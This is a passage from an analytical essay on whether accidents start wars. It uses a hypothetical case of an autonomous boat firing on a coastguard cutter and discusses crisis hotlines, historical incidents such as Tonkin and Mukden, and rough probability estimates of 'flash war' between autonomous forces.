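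All these rules concern behaviour that the other side can film, so nobody would have to hand over software. They would also settle questions that remain open when a craft has no crew. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone near the Philippines while the American ship operating it protested by radio. China said it was removing a hazard to navigation, which would have been much harder to claim about a crewed boat, and returned the drone five days later.

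In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, is working on CATALINK, a global crisis communication system meant to keep working when ordinary networks fail. It would give leaders of several countries simple devices for sending short encrypted messages, and each message would have more than one route. The designs would be open to inspection, because no government would trust a device that its rival had built in secret.

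CATALINK would help most in a war that had already damaged satellites and cables. It would not have made anyone in Beijing more willing to talk in 2023. The networks around the reef probably work well enough, but CATALINK could still help around the reef if jamming had cut the usual links or if a third state had a reason to interfere with them.

### A message from the reef

Suppose A and B have a hotline between their naval headquarters. About ten minutes after the shots, A's duty officer could report that one of A's uncrewed boats had fired on B's cutter, give the time and position, and say that no officer had approved the shots. He could add that A had ordered all its armed boats to hold fire and return to port by a named route. He could also offer medical help, without sending a ship uninvited, and promise another report within the hour.

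A's first message should leave out why the boat fired, and A can add the cause once it knows it. A's officers might initially suspect the classification software, false position signals or an intruder, and their first guess could easily be wrong. Corrections to the first American account of Flight 655 made it easier for Iranians to suspect a cover story. If this were the US-China arrangement, the officer should also not have to work out whether the boat's software counts as an advanced model before choosing which line to use.

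B might not believe a word of it, since A would also have reason to apologise after a deliberate attack. The same Bayes' rule that explains false missile warnings, written here in odds, shows how much B should learn from what A does:

odds of an accident afterwards = odds before × (chance that A acts this way after an accident ÷ chance that A acts this way after a deliberate attack)

The table uses invented figures and assumes that B starts out thinking an accident and an attack equally likely. Each row stands alone.

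| What A does | Chance after an accident | Chance after a deliberate attack | B's estimate that it was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends an apology | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Withdraws all its boats while B watches | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Stays silent for six hours | 10% | 40% | 20% |

Withdrawing the boats is convincing because an attacker would give up something by doing it, and a state that had just opened a campaign for the reef would not normally leave. The message still matters because it lets B's officers know what to look for. Without it, armed boats suddenly moving at night could alarm them further.

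If a crisis has already led B to put the chance of an accident at only 10%, the apology raises its estimate to 14% and the withdrawal to 47%. A would then have to offer more, such as letting B's investigators examine the boat. Silence is damaging in this example because A would normally report an accident. It would mean much less between two states that never call each other.

### Slow, dishonest or unanswered

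Hotlines are too slow to help with the first two steps or with any fighting between machines, which could be over before A's duty officer could send a message. They can help more with decisions that people make. If B's ministers need an hour to meet and approve a strike on the shore station, a message that arrives after ten minutes gives them 50 minutes to consider it. B's navy could shorten that time by authorizing commanders in advance to retaliate, and the hotline would then lose most of its value.

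A's boat could send the first notice itself by automatically reporting each shot to both headquarters within seconds. But the notice would repeat the boat's mistakes, including a false position and the labeling of the cutter as an attack craft, and B's officers might find that more insulting than receiving no notice.

Leaders also lie on hotlines. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter protested over the Moscow line. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet forces had just killed its leader. Carter did not believe him and said so publicly. The lie therefore did little harm at the time, but it would have made Carter more sceptical of the next Soviet explanation, even if it were true.

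A false answer can occasionally be convenient for both sides. In February 2018, a column of fighters attacked a base in eastern Syria where American soldiers were stationed. American officers called their Russian counterparts, who said the attackers were not theirs. American aircraft and artillery then killed many of the fighters, including mercenaries from the Russian company Wagner. The Russian officers may have lied or not known who the attackers were. Either way, because Russia had disowned the men before they died, the two governments could avoid treating the battle as a clash between their armies.

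Refusal to answer is the more serious problem for Washington and Beijing. China has refused calls to show anger. In 2017, Russia twice responded to American attacks on its ally by announcing that it was suspending the Syria memorandum, although American officers said the calls continued. A government may find this an attractive way to protest because it kills no one and is easy to reverse. But it also prevents the other side from explaining what happened when it most needs to.

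The planned American-Chinese memorandum could reduce that danger by committing each side to receive messages even when it refuses to talk. A telephone call fails if nobody answers, but the Washington-Moscow teleprinters installed in 1963 could print a message even if the two governments were not speaking. Each side could promise only to keep a text terminal staffed, confirm that a message had arrived and pass it to its leaders at once. B's ministers could then refuse to speak to A for a week and still read, before they met, that the boats were going home.

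## Do accidents start wars?

Hotlines and safety rules can prevent wars only if accidents can cause them. Jervis argues more generally in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that a theory of arms control has to rest on a theory of what causes war. Many historians doubt that accidents cause wars. Pottinger and Turpin argue in *The Myth of Accidental Wars* (2024) that if a military mishap led to war between the United States and China, it would be because Beijing had decided the time was right, not because of a misunderstanding.

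### Wars as decisions

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey examined the origins of nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth for *The Causes of War*, first published in 1973, and found it difficult to identify one that was accidental. *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of the 2025 edition, quotes Blainey's conclusion that leaders often do not intend a war's length and bloodiness, or their own defeat. Blainey argues that most wars start because both sides are optimistic that they will win. On this view, the four deaths on the cutter would not lead B to war, because they would not improve its navy's chances.

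Pottinger and Turpin point to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The planners meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had its location wrong, and three Chinese journalists died. Many Chinese people never accepted that it was a mistake, yet there was no serious prospect of war. Leaders can choose not to go to war even after a deliberate attack. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), an extract from an article by Erik Lin-Greenberg, notes that an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers in January 2024 without starting a war between the United States and Iran.

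Restraint after one incident doesn't guarantee peace. Lin-Greenberg also cites Iran's missile and drone attack on Israel in April 2024, which did not lead to full-scale war. Fourteen months later, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme and the two countries fought for twelve days. But Israel chose to attack, which supports Blainey's argument that wars start by choice rather than by accident.

Blainey's argument is partly true by definition. Somebody has to order an army to fight, so almost any war counts as chosen, including one that ministers order because they believe a false report. If B invaded A because B mistook the shots at the cutter for the start of an offensive, he could still call the war intended. Kapitonenko (2026), in *Mistaken and Accidental Wars*, considers the opposition between accidental and deliberate war misleading for a similar reason. He reserves "accidental" for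 wars that begin without a clear intention to fight, often because escalation gets out of control. A more useful question for anyone designing safeguards is whether the war would have happened without the accident.

### July 1914

The First World War used to be the standard example of an accidental war. In that account, once one army mobilised, railway timetables and war plans forced the others to follow, and diplomats lost control. Quackenbush (2023) writes in *The problem with accidental war* that modern research suggests the war began through deliberate choices.

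The historian Marc Trachtenberg has done much to weaken the older account. He argues that Russian ministers approved early military preparations on 24 and 25 July 1914, knowing that these could provoke Germany, and tried to keep them secret. On 6 August, after the war had begun, the French president, Raymond Poincaré, feared that Germany might accept an American offer of mediation, because peace then would have left Germany as strong as before.

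Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), in *New Light on 1914?*, disagree about which governments chose war. Two of Trachtenberg's critics, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, think he makes the French and Russians look too much like the Germans, who wanted to fight before Russia grew stronger. Neither he nor these critics blame the timetables for the war.

Accepting a risk of war is different from wanting one. Trachtenberg says most Russian leaders were willing to accept a confrontation over Serbia, though few hoped for war. Several governments seem to have taken steps that each made war more likely, while hoping the others would back down.

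### Risks that leaders create on purpose

The strategist Thomas Schelling thought leaders could choose a risk of war without choosing war. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader can more credibly do something that might get out of hand, such as sending warships close to the other side's. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* quotes him calling this "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war".

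In an invented example, B values the reef at 5 units and would lose 100 in a war. If A's manoeuvres create a 10% chance of war, B loses 10 units on average by staying at the reef, so it should leave. But A runs the same risk. If A would also lose 100 in a war, the manoeuvres make sense only if A values the reef at more than 10 units or expects B to leave before much can go wrong.

According to RJISSF, an online forum on international security, Schelling's strategy assumes that inadvertent war is a strong possibility. If leaders always kept control, the 10% risk would actually be zero and B could ignore the warships. Quackenbush therefore asks what would be left of theories of deterrence and bargaining if wars never began by accident. One answer is that the threat can work as long as B believes the risk is real.

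Governments have often acted as if accidents start wars. In late July 1914 France kept its troops about ten kilometres back from the German border, partly to avoid an inadvertent clash and partly to make Germany look like the aggressor. Precautions like this may be one reason accidental wars are so hard to find.

### Submarines, radars and a bear

Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, studied how a conventional war could turn nuclear even if neither side wanted it to. In the 1980s the US Navy planned to hunt Soviet submarines in northern waters early in any war in Europe. Some of those submarines carried the nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union relied on for retaliation. American captains might have considered sinking them a normal part of the campaign, but Soviet leaders might have seen their deterrent disappearing and felt pressure to use it before they lost it. Air attacks on warning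 radars could have had a similar effect.

Posen's argument applies to countries that are already fighting. It explains how a limited war could become much worse, but it is less useful for explaining how a single mistake in peacetime could start a war.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used the records of American nuclear forces to test normal accident theory against the more hopeful high-reliability theory. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

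The alarm that created the danger was a safety measure. Sagan argues that adding safeguards can make a system more complex and so cause new kinds of accident. But the fighters were armed to shoot down bombers, and they would have found no bombers. Sagan gives strong evidence of how often dangerous errors happen, but much weaker evidence of what governments would do afterwards.

### Johnson's argument about AI

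*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) applies Posen's three causes of inadvertent escalation to AI. One is the security dilemma, in which a state's measures to protect itself make its rival feel less safe. Suppose state A uses AI to find state B's submarines in order to protect its own merchant ships. B cannot know that A will spare the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, so it may disperse them or put them on alert. A could then mistake B's reaction for unprovoked preparations to attack.

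The second cause is the "fog of war", the confusion of fighting on incomplete information. Johnson expects faster operations and digital disinformation to make this worse. In his example, a third party could pose as a state's rival and attack its nuclear command network, making the state believe that a first strike is coming. The third cause is a preference for offensive plans. Dependence on digital networks adds to the danger because each side may see an advantage in attacking the other's networks first.

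Johnson's argument is theoretical and was published before any confirmed case of an autonomous weapon killing someone. It shows what could happen, but not how likely it is. Johnson also does not claim that speed alone causes wars. He agrees with scholars who think technology affects the causes of war mainly by changing how leaders see the balance of power, and much less through its effects on the battlefield.

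In *History Teaches*, Trachtenberg doubts that the fear of a surprise attack was ever a major problem in international politics. He treats war as the outcome of a political process that may take years, in which military considerations play a limited part. If he is right, a machine that reacts in a tenth of a second makes little difference to the risk of war between states with no serious quarrel.

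In *My Story*, however, Trachtenberg (2021) recalls arguing with political scientists who thought that shifts in the military balance pushed states towards war. When he checked their claim against the early Cold War, he found "to my amazement" that they were right, and that such shifts had greatly influenced events between 1945 and 1952. Military technology can therefore matter a great deal, but it does so by making leaders think they must act before an advantage disappears.

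The risk of accidental war also depends on institutions. The Diplomat's *North Korea and the Fallacy of Accidental Wars* (2013) lists poor communication, domestic conflict and weak control over commanders among the conditions that increase it. A faster machine would leave less time to compensate for these problems, though it would not create them.

### Cause, trigger or pretext

An accident is the cause of a war if the two states would otherwise have stayed at peace. It is a trigger if it set off a war that a crisis had already made possible, and a pretext if leaders had already decided to fight and needed an excuse.

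Clear examples of accidents causing wars are very rare. The nearest may be a border clash between Greece and Bulgaria in October 1925. In one version, a Greek soldier ran across the border after his dog and a Bulgarian sentry shot him. Greece invaded, and about 50 people died before the League of Nations persuaded it to withdraw and pay compensation. Even here, the two countries had been quarrelling over Macedonia for years.

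Incidents that triggered wars are easier to find. On the night of 7 July 1937, Japanese troops on exercise near the Marco Polo Bridge, outside Beijing, heard shots and found that one of their men was missing. He soon returned unhurt, but his commanders had already demanded to search a nearby Chinese town, and fighting broke out. Local officers arranged a truce, but both governments sent reinforcements, and by August they were in a war that lasted eight years. Japan had been taking Chinese territory since 1931, so another incident could easily have set off the same war.

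*How America and China Could Stumble to War*, in The National Interest, describes "accelerants", conditions that can turn a collision into a war, such as uncertainty about the facts and attacks on command systems. *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an essay by Schelling in Air & Space Forces Magazine, discusses a fictional example, Pat Frank's novel *Alas, Babylon*, in which a stray American rocket inflames a Middle East crisis. The novel's Soviet leaders also believe they are about to lose their military advantage, so the rocket is only part of the reason for the war.

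The classic pretext for war is the Mukden incident of September 1931. Japanese army officers blew up a short stretch of railway near the city of Mukden, in north-eastern China, blamed Chinese saboteurs and seized the city without their government's permission. Pottinger and Turpin cite the seizure as a rare modern case of commanders starting a conflict on their own. A government that wanted a war today could similarly stage a malfunction by sending an uncrewed boat where its rival was bound to destroy it.

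The Gulf of Tonkin incident shows how hard it can be to tell whether an error triggered a conflict or gave leaders a pretext for it. On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them. Historians now generally agree that no attack took place, and that the crews misread their radar and sonar in bad weather. Within hours, the American commander at the scene reported doubts about the attack. President Johnson ordered air strikes anyway, and on 7 August Congress authorised him to use force.

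The Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964 is probably the clearest case of false sensor contacts leading to a real attack on another state. But North Vietnamese boats had attacked one of the American destroyers two days earlier, and that spring officials had drafted a resolution similar to the one Congress passed after the incident. The United States sent its first combat units only in March 1965, after several more decisions. Without the false contacts, the American air strikes on North Vietnam would probably not have happened that week, but the larger war might well have come anyway.

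### What a record without wars can prove

Suppose historians list 100 comparable accidents, none of which led to war. If each accident had the same risk *p* of causing a war, and the accidents were independent, then:

chance of no war in *n* accidents = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each accident has a probability *p* of starting a war, the chance that 100 accidents start none falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. A higher risk would have produced at least one war more than 95% of the time, so 3% is the 95% upper bound on *p*. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of accidents.

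| Accidents without a war | 95% upper bound on the risk per accident |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true risk could be far lower, but even a small risk adds up over many accidents. If each accident had a 0.1% chance of starting a war, 100 accidents would pass without a war about 90% of the time, but 1,000 would carry a 63% chance of at least one. It would take 50 years to reach 1,000 accidents at 20 a year, and five years at 200 a year.

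The table doesn't help with the accident at the reef, because there is still no clear public case like it. Without any cases, analysts can't use the table to put an upper bound below 100% on the chance that such an accident would start a war. They can use older incidents instead, but only by assuming that governments would react to a machine's mistake as they reacted to a captain's.

Real accidents are also not independent, because they cluster in crises, when the same few leaders make the decisions. If 100 accidents belonged to just five crises, and the outcome of each crisis depended entirely on those leaders, the record would contain only five independent results, and the upper bound would be 45% per crisis.

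Dependence can also make the 63% too high. Suppose the 1,000 accidents fell into 50 crises of 20 each, and in each crisis either all the accidents could start a war or none could. At the same average risk of 0.1% per accident, the chance of at least one war would be only about 5%.

The risk of war also varies from one accident to the next. In another invented example, 990 accidents happen in calm periods with a risk of 0.01% each, and ten happen in crises with a risk of 5% each. The average risk is 0.06%, but the ten crisis accidents account for more than 80% of the expected wars. Even a long record of harmless accidents in calm periods would therefore be almost no help in estimating the risk from an accident in a crisis.

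Many accidents become public late or never. In November 1961, during the Berlin crisis, an electronic failure made it seem for four minutes that the United States might be under nuclear attack, and bombers carrying hydrogen bombs moved onto runways. The public learned of the alert in April 1962, from a New York Times report that Goldstein and Miller quote in *Accidental War*.

Because governments can hide an accident that leads to nothing but can't hide a war, the public record leaves out some harmless accidents. Accidents are therefore more common than the record suggests, and each one is less likely to start a war. The risk of an accident starting a war in a given year stays the same.

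Classification may cause a larger error in the other direction, by undercounting accidental wars. Researchers can keep the count at zero almost indefinitely if they treat cases like the Gulf of Tonkin incident as pretexts and cases like the Marco Polo Bridge incident as parts of existing conflicts. Nuclear war poses a further problem, because a major one might leave no survivors to study its cause.

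### Percentages for a "flash war"

Estimating the probability of a "flash war" between machines requires at least three numbers: how often rival autonomous systems meet, how often one of them makes a dangerous error, and how often such an error leads to war. None of the three is known, so the ranges below are guesses.

| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per year | 100 | 10,000 |
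| Dangerous errors per encounter | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that an error leads to war | 0.1% | 3% |
| Expected wars | One in 100,000 years | Three a year |

The results differ by a factor of 300,000. The high result plainly doesn't describe the present, but no single guess in that column is obviously wrong, so someone could reach almost any percentage by choosing within these ranges. Surveying experts doesn't solve the problem, because an average of their answers measures only opinion. Weather forecasters learn to give accurate probabilities because they find out the next day whether it rained, but nobody has seen a flash war or a long series of near misses between autonomous forces.

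Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* points to a deeper limit on predicting particular wars. In one common theory, wars happen because leaders are uncertain about each other's strength or resolve. But the same uncertainty exists in many crises that end peacefully, so an outsider could tell the two kinds of crisis apart only by knowing more than the leaders do. Researchers might still be able to estimate long-run averages, but only with many more cases than exist.

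Comparisons of risk are easier to defend than exact estimates. When the risk per encounter is small, halving the number of encounters roughly halves the expected number of wars. A's navy can therefore have good reason to keep its boats away from B's coastguard without knowing whether the risk per encounter is one in a thousand or one in a million.

### What more autonomy would change

Blainey's argument depends on leaders deciding to fight. Autonomous boats could make the first few decisions instead, and two fleets could exchange fire before either government knew. But boats can't mobilise an army or order an invasion. Governments would have to give machines far more authority than they have now for machines alone to start a full-scale war.

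The sceptics also assume that governments control their forces. Autonomy could strengthen that control, because a patrol boat has no political ambitions, unlike the officers who seized Mukden. But an intruder who altered the software might control all 40 of A's boats, whereas a rebellious captain controls one ship. Because the boats would share software, an error in one would also be more likely to occur in the others.

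Autonomous weapons make Schelling's theory more realistic. In most Cold War confrontations, a person still had to decide whether to fire and could refuse, so it was doubtful that leaders were really leaving anything to chance. If A sends armed autonomous boats to the reef with standing permission to shoot, it does leave something to chance. B may back down because it takes the danger more seriously, but if it stays, nobody aboard A's boats can decide at the last moment to hold fire.

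Losing machines instead of crews makes some accidents easier to absorb, as Lin-Greenberg's drone wargame suggests, but B's cutter had a crew.

The largest effect of autonomous weapons might be to make leaders more optimistic about winning. If A's leaders believe their uncrewed fleet could take the reef in a day without losing a sailor, Blainey's theory predicts that they will be more willing to fight, even if the boats never make a mistake. B's leaders may be just as confident in their own machines. Neither side can test its software against the other's in peacetime, so both could keep believing they would win.
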